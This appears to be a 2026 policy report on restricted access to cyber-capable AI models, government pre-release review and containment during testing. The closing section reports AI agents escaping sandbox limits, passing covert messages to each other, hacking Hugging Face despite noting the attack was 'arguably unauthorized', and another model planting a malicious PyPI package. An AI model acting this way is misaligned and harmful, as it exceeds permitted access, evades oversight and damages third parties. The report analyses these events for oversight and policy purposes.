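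These numbers matter because Glasswing depends on defenders finding flaws and installing patches before attackers get a comparable model. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have such models within 6 to 12 months. On that estimate, users would have at least four months to update if a maintainer patched a flaw in the second month, but might have none if the flaw waited in a queue until the sixth. Once maintainers are fully occupied, finding more flaws therefore does little to help defenders stay ahead.

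Companies can patch their own code faster than open-source projects, which often rely on volunteers. Customers of Claude Security, a scanning product that used the generally available Opus 4.7, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. The head start may therefore help large firms most, even though they also depend on open-source code. AI developers have begun to direct more support to repairs. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a $35 million fund of Claude credits, partly for open-source developers who fix vulnerabilities. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* describes OpenAI's counterpart, Patch the Planet, an initiative with the security firm Trail of Bits. However, credits pay for more use of a model, while the shortage is of people to review and test the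 fixes.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI started its programme in February 2026, two months before Glasswing, and aimed it at a much larger group. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code" could come from someone who wants to patch the software or someone who wants to attack it. OpenAI therefore considered who was asking as well as what they asked for. Individuals could verify their identity with a photo of a government ID, which the company Persona processes (Willison, 2026).

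In April OpenAI announced that it would expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. For the highest tiers, it also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a more permissive model that can analyse compiled software without its source code. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argued that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". OpenAI wanted objective criteria and, over time, automated checks. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's approach. But Willison noted that users who wanted the best tools still had to submit an additional application, so OpenAI was also choosing among defenders.

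The programme had three levels of access by May. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates them with a published flaw in React Server Components, which many websites use. When a user asked for a working exploit, standard GPT-5.5 refused. With trusted access, the same model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on. It then declined to run the exploit against a live website when asked, and offered a defensive check instead. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive version, built a tool to attack the site and tried it on the test server.

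The second request included no evidence that the user owned the website. At the most permissive level, safety therefore depends on OpenAI vetting users well and noticing if one later attacks someone else's system. OpenAI said that its safeguards would continue to block malware deployment, credential theft and the exploitation of third-party systems. But the model often has to rely on what the user says to tell whether a system belongs to a third party.

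In August OpenAI reorganised access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue for most defenders and Daybreak Red for offensive specialists. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of how often models complete advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red access, completed 95.0%. Blue removes outer filters that get in the way of ordinary defensive work, but the model's training still makes it refuse nearly all of these requests. Red access therefore carries most of the risk and creates most of the need for careful vetting.

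OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two flaws in Chrome's V8 engine that an attacker could chain together, and reported them to Google, which issued a fix. It also found more than 400 operating system kernel flaws that could give an attacker higher privileges, along with serious flaws in a database and a mobile operating system. OpenAI was still working with partners and open-source developers to disclose and fix these other flaws, and did not report how many had been patched, so its results are harder to judge than Anthropic's open-source figures. In April, OpenAI had reported that its scanning tool, Codex Security, had contributed to fixing more than 3,000 serious vulnerabilities.

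### How the companies vet users

Anthropic moved closer to OpenAI's approach in October, when it put Glasswing members into the highest tier of an expanded Cyber Verification Program. The table below summarises the two companies' later rules.

| Tier | Who may apply | What approved users may do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether flaws are real |
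| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users each | Authorised attack exercises and exploit development |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users each | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals, companies and governments | Defensive work such as code review and malware analysis |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations, with rare exceptions | Advanced security assessments and vulnerability research |

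Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* requires a company's own attack team to provide proof of an established security programme, confirmation that someone with authority over the systems approves every test in advance, and evidence of skill, such as certificates or published research. An outside testing firm can qualify with an industry accreditation or a recent public credit for discovering a flaw. Anthropic reviews every Specialized Access application with the US government. Anthropic bans denial-of-service attacks, extortion, physical damage and mass destruction of data in every tier. It usually requires users to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse, and it can withdraw access if it sees a violation.

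OpenAI asks organisations about their security capabilities and planned work, and buying a contract does not guarantee approval. Its most capable specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires approval beyond Daybreak Red. Neither company lets approved users simply pass their access on to customers. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) instead describes a partner programme in which firms such as Accenture and Cisco use the models on their customers' behalf.

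Published requirements improve on Glasswing's original selection because applicants can see what evidence they need. But Anthropic accepts an organisation's own assurance on several points, including background checks and controls on network traffic. A certificate also shows only that a tester is competent, not that every target has agreed to a test.

### The unauthorised access to Mythos

Glasswing's controls failed almost immediately. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that a handful of people in a private Discord chat gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group used that person's access and guessed the model's location using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company. About two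 weeks later, Bloomberg reported that the group was still using the model, though not for cyberattacks.

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment. Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic’s Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* reports that there was no evidence of any effect on Anthropic's core systems. The group appears to have reached a running copy of the model, not its weights, so Anthropic could still cut off access once it knew whom to block. But a developer that can monitor a model may still fail to notice an intruder, particularly one who comes in through a contractor.

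David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, said that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access, which made a leak nearly inevitable. His further claim that China must already have breached the model is speculation, but the risk of a leak is a reason not to expand access without stronger controls on individual users. Anthropic's later limits of 25 or 75 users per organisation in its two higher tiers reduce this risk, although Defense Access has no default limit.

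### Who gets protected?

Even if the controls work, restriction "only buys time", according to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*. Other American companies will develop similar abilities, and Chinese developers have repeatedly caught up within months, partly through distillation. Anthropic largely agrees, and its forecast of 6 to 12 months implies a short lead. The disagreement is over how to use that time.

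The Stimson Center, an American think tank, argues that restrictions draw money and political attention away from patching and resilience. It notes that the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the budget of CISA, the federal agency responsible for civilian cyber defence. Glasswing's backlog supports the think tank's view that repair needs more investment. The backlog is a weaker argument against restricting access, because a government can fund repairs while a company limits who uses its model. The Stimson Center concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos.

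A private company's choice of users also affects competition. Axios observes that security firms with access may find flaws and build products that their competitors cannot match. Just Security adds that schools, hospitals and utilities without strong defences may move to cloud services run by the few large companies that had early access. OpenAI's partner programme lets a hospital benefit without being vetted itself, but the hospital must pay one of OpenAI's approved partners.

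Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body, with members from companies and the public sector, might eventually be best placed to do this work. Such a body could also hear appeals from organisations that a developer turned away. So far, the US government has been the main outside influence on access, which is a poor substitute for neutral selection, especially for foreign applicants. According to Just Security, the administration reportedly opposed an early plan to add 70 organisations to Glasswing.

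Countries outside the initial group had good reason to object, because their banks and power companies run much of the same software, but American companies were deciding who could search it for flaws. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) warns that most governments and central banks could come to depend on US firms for cybersecurity. It advises middle powers to share threat information, set up cross-border response teams and negotiate with AI companies as a bloc. Europe's experience suggests that pressure can work. Just Security described European allies as sidelined, but OpenAI then decided to give the European Commission access, and the EU said that Anthropic had offered it Mythos.

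When a Glasswing member patches widely used software, users everywhere can install the fix, including those in countries without access. This is the best answer to the objection that restricted access protects only those who have it. Such patches do not help with national software that no member uses, or with old systems that no longer receive updates. Countries without access also cannot use the model to check their own critical systems before attackers have comparable tools.

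### How open weights change the timetable

The length of the head start depends partly on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates the gap at 4 to 7 months, based on two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The gap was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Because the newer estimate relies on only two models, it is a better guide to the size of the gap than to how fast the gap will shrink.

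CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged GLM-5.2's overall capabilities to be similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. GLM-5.2 was new in June 2026, so it was about half a year behind, a gap similar to the one AISI found. If the gap AISI found also applied to Mythos Preview, an open model could have matched it between August and November 2026, sooner than Anthropic forecast for other companies in general.

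Some tests found no gap. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that the security firms Graphistry and Semgrep found GLM-5.2 on par with leading American models at investigating incidents and discovering vulnerabilities. These results are compatible with AISI's, because discovering a flaw is only part of an attack. Graphistry also suggested that the model's developer, the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), may have distilled GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios' request for comment.

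SecureWorld's *Alert* draws the stronger conclusion that GLM-5.2 undermines the case for restricting access to Mythos. It cites the security researcher Niels Provos and Saif Khan, who helped design US export controls. Both have argued that restricting American models without a plan for open rivals does not slow the spread of cyber capabilities and leaves American defenders worse equipped. But even a four-month lead over open models is longer than the standard 90-day disclosure period, and it is useful if defenders have access to the restricted model during those months and maintainers have the staff to act on what the defenders find.

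### The argument over publishing weights

Open weights help defenders whom no company has approved. A small utility or a government outside the American programmes can download a model, adapt it to its own systems and run it without sending sensitive code to a foreign company. No supplier or foreign government can switch off the copy. The Stimson Center adds that many countries outside the West find open models cheaper and easier to adapt to local conditions, and that they make research easier to reproduce. A researcher can test the same open model a year later, whereas the developer of a closed model may have changed or retired it.

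Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* argues that open communities spread the work of detecting, verifying, coordinating and patching across many people. In a closed project, only one organisation can see and fix the code, which makes that organisation a single point of failure. This is a good argument for open software but applies less directly to open weights. Maintainers of open-source projects can use a closed model to find flaws, as Glasswing showed. They need open weights only if the closed model's owner refuses them access, charges too much or requires data they cannot share.

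One argument for restraint is that developers permanently lose control of a model once its weights are public, since users can then train it further for attacks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 is only a few months behind American models in capability but far behind them on safety. The Decoder's account of AISI's findings reports that open models are also much cheaper to run. Defenders benefit from the lower cost too, but it does not help them install patches faster.

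Z.ai tried a compromise with its next model, GLM-5.3. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company announced in August 2026 that it would delay publishing the weights for two weeks because the model was so capable of finding and exploiting flaws. It planned to use the time to test the model and strengthen its safety and security controls. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary guardrails with the lasting registration requirements at OpenAI and Anthropic. Z.ai's choice fits the view that security ultimately comes from broad access after a short period of caution.

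Z.ai's two-week delay showed that an open-weight developer can treat cyber capability as a reason to wait, even while competing with American companies. But two weeks is very little time. The average serious flaw found by Mythos Preview took about that long to patch, not counting the time users need to install the patch. Z.ai also planned to use the two weeks to work on controls that users could later remove. A delay would achieve more if, in the meantime, defenders used a version of the model hosted by Z.ai and reported what they found.

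A norm could build on this by making release gradual. A developer would test the model without its safeguards, give vetted defenders hosted access, and publish the weights after an agreed interval. The interval could match the 90-day disclosure period or depend on how many of the serious flaws already had patches. A tiered version would let developers publish weaker models immediately and apply the wait only above a capability threshold. The threshold would need to account for models that anyone can already download, since holding back a model that offers no additional capability would hurt defenders more than attackers.

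Such a norm would achieve little without China, whose companies produce the leading open-weight models. Just Security argues that safeguards can work only if they cover every model with dangerous abilities, including Chinese open ones, and that this will take regulation and negotiation. It recommends that the US and China hold targeted talks while continuing to compete. Chatham House reports that during the Trump-Xi summit in May 2026, the two governments said they would resume their AI safety dialogue, which had been on hold since 2024.

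China has some reason to agree. Its companies were not part of Glasswing, so they could not use the same tools to prepare for Mythos-level attacks, and criminals can turn a Chinese open model against Chinese targets. But the Stimson Center points out that open models also win China users and influence abroad. A long delay would weaken that advantage while American companies continued to sell access to their closed models. A bargain would probably have to give Chinese defenders something in return, such as early warning of flaws in software that both countries use. American officials may be reluctant to offer this, because Chinese intelligence services could use the same information before the flaws are patched.

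Checking whether a developer had waited would be fairly easy, because anyone can see when it publishes the weights. It would be much harder to confirm that the developer had tested the model properly beforehand, or that it had not given early copies to its own government.

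## What have governments asked developers to do before release?

Under their own frameworks, developers decide when a cyber-capable model is ready for release. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invited developers to let the US government test their most capable models before release. He had called off an earlier signing in May because he feared the order would weaken American companies in their race with China. The May version gave the government up to 90 days to review a model, and the final one gives it 30, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an even earlier draft would have made review mandatory.

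### The order of 2 June

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of cyber capabilities and to design a voluntary framework with developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence, uses the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", after consulting White House, military and cybersecurity officials. The order does not state the threshold, and agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate".

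Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building is likely to be covered. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who will use the model next. The order places the 30 days before release to those partners, although press reports often describe them as a period before public release. For Mythos Preview, the government's access would have come before Project Glasswing began. The order sets no minimum length for the partners' access, although that is when defenders would find and patch flaws.

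Thirty days is enough to run existing tests but probably not to design new ones. The Straits Times reports that AISI needed five months to build and secure its Zero Energy range, and that a model solved the range the first time AISI used it. The government therefore has to prepare harder tests before it knows which model will need them.

The order also does not require a developer to delay release or add safeguards after a worrying result. The test it describes measures what a model can do, and the order does not mention testing how well safeguards would prevent misuse. Section 3 rules out using its provisions to create a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A developer could give the NSA a model, learn that it was covered, and release it a month later without changing anything.

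Other parts of the order address the shortage of people to repair flaws. The Treasury was to set up a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to confirm vulnerabilities, prevent duplicate scanning and prioritise patches. The order also directs the homeland security department to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) concludes that the order is voluntary in form but creates significant institutional structures.

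### The centre that had the agreements

The government already had testing agreements with the main developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs in 2024 with what became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. The agreements gave CAISI access to most of the leading American closed models.

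However, the order gave the main decision to the NSA. The Commerce Department has a consulting role in setting up the process, but the NSA director does not have to consult it before designating a model. An intelligence agency is well placed to judge whether an exploit would work against a serious target. It also has an interest in using exploits, which could make it reluctant to share what it learns with the companies that need to fix the flaws.

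Administration officials soon told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. By August, members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped.

In November the centre still had no permanent head (Associated Press, *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026). One director had lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The centre also had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

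Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could soften the centre's findings to please the industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring it influence and money. Both could happen. As long as the centre publishes nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether anyone has changed its findings.

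### How voluntary was the arrangement?

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, following Amazon's report of a jailbreak. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). The risk consultancy RANE (2026) reports that the White House was worried about Chinese access to Mythos 5.

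The directive did not legally contradict the order. The order's promise not to create a licence applies only to its own section on frontier models, and the Commerce Department acted under separate export powers. In practice, Anthropic still needed a licence for 18 days to export the models or make them available to foreigners inside the country. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter of 30 June in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ended the restriction and wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either.

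Lutnick explained that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). That explanation gives other developers no standard to prepare for. Export controls are also poorly suited to jailbreaks, because they restrict users by nationality and an American criminal can use the same jailbreak. They stopped all use of Fable only because Anthropic could not tell which users were American. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises developers to consider whether they need nationality checks. A company with such checks could keep selling to Americans under a similar order, even if it had not fixed the flaw.

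OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June, while Anthropic's models were still offline. OpenAI said in its announcement that it was starting with a small group of partners at the government's request and had told the government who they were, though it still planned a general release within weeks. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) puts the group at about 20 companies and says the government approved their participation, which goes further than being told about it. If officials could remove a name, they were already choosing who got the model, more than a month before the agencies' deadline for designing a framework to do so.

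According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI described its own limit as voluntary. There is some evidence for this, since the company had been previewing the model with officials for a month and said that the government supported a wider launch unless further testing raised concerns. But OpenAI had also just seen what could happen to a competitor. How much this influenced its decision is unknown, though few companies would have refused such a request in those two weeks.

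A government can also use its say over trusted partners to reward or punish companies. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that this could "open the door to potential weaponization" against firms in conflict with the administration. Anthropic was already suing over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk, but it publicly welcomed the June order as an important step.

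The order was voluntary in that developers could refuse without violating it. But the government controls exports and is a major customer, so refusing would be a considerable risk. This pressure may improve compliance, but it also makes compliance weak evidence that companies accept the norm. They might stop cooperating if a later administration stopped applying pressure.

### The framework nobody outside could read

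The agencies finished the framework by their deadline at the start of August. On 3 August the White House would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials went through it the next day with companies that reportedly included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, according to Citizen Digital's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*. The White House planned to share the details only with participating companies. It still had not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

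Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) points out that companies outside the process, researchers and US allies would have to guess how the framework worked. It was also unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner. This is a practical problem for allies because their hospitals and banks may run software that an American model can break into.

A Semafor columnist partly defends the secrecy. He accepts that secret approval would be unacceptable for medicines or cars, but argues that there is little to hide because no mature method yet exists for certifying AI models as safe. In his view, the framework mainly gives the government early knowledge of upcoming models. That knowledge may be valuable for offensive and defensive cyber operations, which a government would want to keep private anyway.

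This is a reasonable argument for classifying the test itself, because a published set of tasks could help attackers, and developers might train their models on it. It is a much weaker argument for hiding the procedure. Without revealing any exploits, the White House could publish how a company submits a model, how long each stage lasts, who may become a partner and how a company can contest a designation. Some results can be public too, since AISI has published detailed accounts of what models did on its cyber ranges.

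Secrecy also limits the framework's value as a norm, because other developers can't follow it and foreign governments can't copy it without reading it. Outsiders can't tell from the order whether GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rated Critical, counted as a covered model. If a developer refused a government request to change a model, its reputation might not suffer, because nobody else would know about the refusal.

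### The exemption for open and cheaper models

The framework covers only closed models. It also says that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Politico's sources, cited by Semafor, said the vetting would focus on the top American products and exempt lower-cost AI.

Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that a framework for cooperation before release was "never going to be the right tool" for Chinese open models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3. Another source said the framework depends on companies wanting the government's goodwill, and that Chinese developers do not care about this. An American request to Moonshot would probably achieve nothing, but officials have other ways to limit the use of Chinese models in the United States. They have considered trade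 restrictions, an official warning against using the models, and a rule that would make American companies that host them liable for security breaches.

That argument does not explain why American open models should be exempt. Meta and Nvidia both develop open models, reportedly attended the August meeting, and have reasons to stay on good terms with Washington. Testing before release also matters more for open models, because their developers cannot withdraw them later. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested that the administration seemed more afraid of a few closed-model companies dominating AI than of Chinese competition. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House, thought the exemption could help Chinese open-source companies.

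A review of 30 days or less would probably have little competitive effect, since it would shorten closed models' lead of 4 to 7 months by a month at most. The delay might matter more for a company that releases several models a year, particularly if the partners' stage added more weeks.

An exemption based on price makes even less sense. A capability threshold already excludes weak models, so exempting cheap ones would affect only those capable enough to be covered. These could be the most useful to criminals, because price matters to them too. Officials told companies at the August meeting that they were considering adding open-weight models to the framework, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*.

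### How Britain and China differ

Britain also relies on voluntary access. The government set up AISI in 2023, and developers let it test many of their models before launch. AISI cannot block a release, and a company can decline to take part or give access too late for the results to affect its plans. AISI's influence comes from the quality of its tests and from publishing its findings, since a developer that ignored a serious one might later have to explain why to customers and ministers. AISI can compare models from rival companies, and it plans to run Zero Energy on models from developers other than OpenAI.

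China, by contrast, has legally required checks before some public releases since August 2023, when its Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect. A company must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm before offering the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. Regulators can delay the launch if unsatisfied. The checks were designed mainly to control content, such as political material and discrimination, so a model could pass while being very good at writing exploits. They also do not apply to research or internal use that never reaches the public in mainland China. Z.ai presented its two-week delay in releasing GLM-5.3's weights as its own decision.

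| | US framework | UK AISI | China's rules for public services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | The NSA and other agencies | AISI | The company, with checks by regulators |
| Who pays for the review | Taxpayers | Taxpayers | Largely the company |
| Who decides on release | The developer | The developer | The regulator |
| What follows a bad result | Nothing specified in the order | Advice, and possibly publication | The company cannot lawfully launch the service |
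| Main concern | Cyber capabilities | Cyber and other severe risks | Content and public order |

China's system shows that a government can require approval before release and still have a competitive AI industry. But Chinese regulators do not mainly check for cyber risks, so the system is not evidence that such approval would make cyber-capable models safer.

### Who should run a permanent system?

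Several AI companies have asked for stricter rules than the June order. On the day Trump signed it, OpenAI published a paper calling for a binding national framework, with mandatory testing by CAISI before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. The Decoder suspects that the companies have a commercial motive as well as real concern, since mandatory reviews favour large companies and could shut cheap Chinese models out of the American market. OpenAI's proposal would also add a great deal of work for CAISI, which has $10 million a year.

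Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded standards body in July 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a federal agency that can block a release.

Hassabis's design addresses the shortage of money and expertise. Testing a frontier model takes a lot of computing power and people whom AI companies pay very well. An industry-funded body could compete for those people, and would not lose its director or budget whenever White House policy changed. It might also admit foreign companies more easily. The danger is that companies would be paying for their own examiner, and a large developer could threaten to leave if the tests became inconvenient, unless a law required it to pay.

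Under Amodei's design, a developer under commercial pressure could not overrule the examiner after a failed test, and a careful company would know that its rivals faced the same limit. During the export control dispute, Anthropic had argued for a power to block models. In a statement quoted by EIN Presswire, it said any such decision should follow a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The June directive is a good argument for such a process, but it also shows the risk of giving an administration more power to block models. An agency could use vague criteria against a company the president disliked. A law would therefore need published grounds for blocking a release, a deadline for the decision and a quick appeal. If the evidence remained classified, the judges or experts hearing the appeal would need clearance to see it.

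Congress could combine the two designs. American stockbrokers already fund a body, FINRA, that writes and enforces rules for them under the supervision of a federal regulator. A similar body funded by AI companies could develop and run the tests, while a public agency approved its standards and alone had the power to stop a release. This would draw on the companies' expertise in measuring a model's ability, which is greater than anyone else's. The agency would decide how much risk the public should accept, because companies have no special claim to make that decision.

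Either design would miss a great deal if it applied only at release. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any public launch. In October the US standards institute, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation. As National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes them, a developer should assess the risks before a training run and start only when its leadership is satisfied with the result. The practices extend the government's requests to earlier stages, but the company still decides whether to proceed.

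### Prospects for a binding rule

The White House moved further towards voluntary measures in September, when it followed the June order with a one-page accord on company self-policing. In October, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Its report is therefore due in early February 2027. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which proposes ways to strengthen the June order, the Federation of American Scientists argued that the public should not have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith" alone.

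Only Congress can create a general power to block models, and the November elections made it more likely to act. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin counts at least 250 Democrats in the next House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate. He thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. But Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. Even if every Democrat voted for the bill, an override would still need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives.

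Wiblin expects more support for narrower measures, such as protecting model weights from theft and requiring companies to report incidents to Congress. Supporters could also attach provisions to spending or defence bills that the president would find hard to veto. Neither route is likely to create Amodei's agency soon, but mandatory incident reports would give Congress information that only the White House and the companies share under the August framework.

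## What should developers do to keep cyber-capable models contained during training and testing?

A model can do harm before release, while its developer is still training and testing it. It may also have fewer safeguards than after release, because developers switch some off to measure its full ability. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that the company had begun to use internally on a small scale. The model failed in ways that OpenAI's pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited use. Norms about release would not have applied to this internal use. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed a much more serious case.

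### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the attack to training runs in May and June for research models that OpenAI did not intend to release. In many of the training environments, the company had not enabled internet access or communication between agents (running copies of a model that carry out tasks over many steps). The agents found ways to reach the internet and to communicate, and began leaving each other messages in a shared internal system.

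| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for others during training |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet; around this time an OpenAI team notices forbidden messages and internet access |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity causes an outage, and OpenAI opens a security incident |
| 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the system; agents regain internet access and start exchanging messages again |
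| 10–12 July | Agents obtain Hugging Face credentials and spread through its servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents' activity |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full technical report |

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test in which models try to turn 898 real vulnerabilities into working attacks. Of these tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages came from that group. Agents that were stuck looked for answers on other companies' systems. Most already had an answer that OpenAI's grader would have accepted, but they had read that the public version of the test also checked how a model found its answer. The attack therefore did not raise their scores.

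Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). The agents still did damage by obtaining some private data and credentials and copying private test material into a public dataset. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events without knowing which model was behind them.

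OpenAI disclosed its role two days after the alert, but the alert came nearly eight weeks after the first unintended internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. Another team had seen some of the agents' messages in May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant the messages were. They treated the outage as an ordinary security problem, repaired the system and resumed the tests.

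The agents' written reasoning also contained warnings. One agent noted that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" but cited solving its task as a reason to continue. OpenAI has since expanded its automated monitoring of such reasoning. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that the company now halts a process if staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert about it is false. This is a sensible default because the process stops when staff are unsure, but it only works if a monitor raises the alert. In July, the alert that exposed the agents came nine days after they obtained Hugging Face credentials.

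### Breaches at other developers and testers

Anthropic searched more than 141,000 of its own test runs and found three breaches, which it disclosed on 30 July. InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026) reports that a testing partner's environment was connected to the internet by mistake. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and the package reached 15 systems before it was removed. Two of the affected companies learned of the breach from Anthropic.

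The faulty evaluations dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency, so a breach could have gone unnoticed for about three months. Three cases in 141,000 runs is roughly one in 47,000. Developers run so many tests that even a rare failure will recur, and they may not find it unless they look for it.

Meta confirmed in August that its Muse Spark model had broken into another company because of a similar testing error. Moonshot's Kimi K3 got past the limits of a test environment based on AISI's software and copied answers from a public website. AISI itself recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs. A containment norm has to cover contractors as well as developers and government testers, and it should make one named party responsible for confirming before each run that the environment is isolated.

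*AISN #78*, a newsletter from the American non-profit Center for AI Safety, judges that the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents did limited damage. But it expects robust containment to take years, while models' abilities advance much faster than computer security.

### Disconnecting models from the internet

On 13 October, several hundred scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published an open letter on containment. Reported signature counts range from more than 200 in NDTV's *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI* to 499 in InfoCom's account six days later, probably in part because people kept signing. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* reports 463 signatories from 34 countries and quotes the letter's recommendations.

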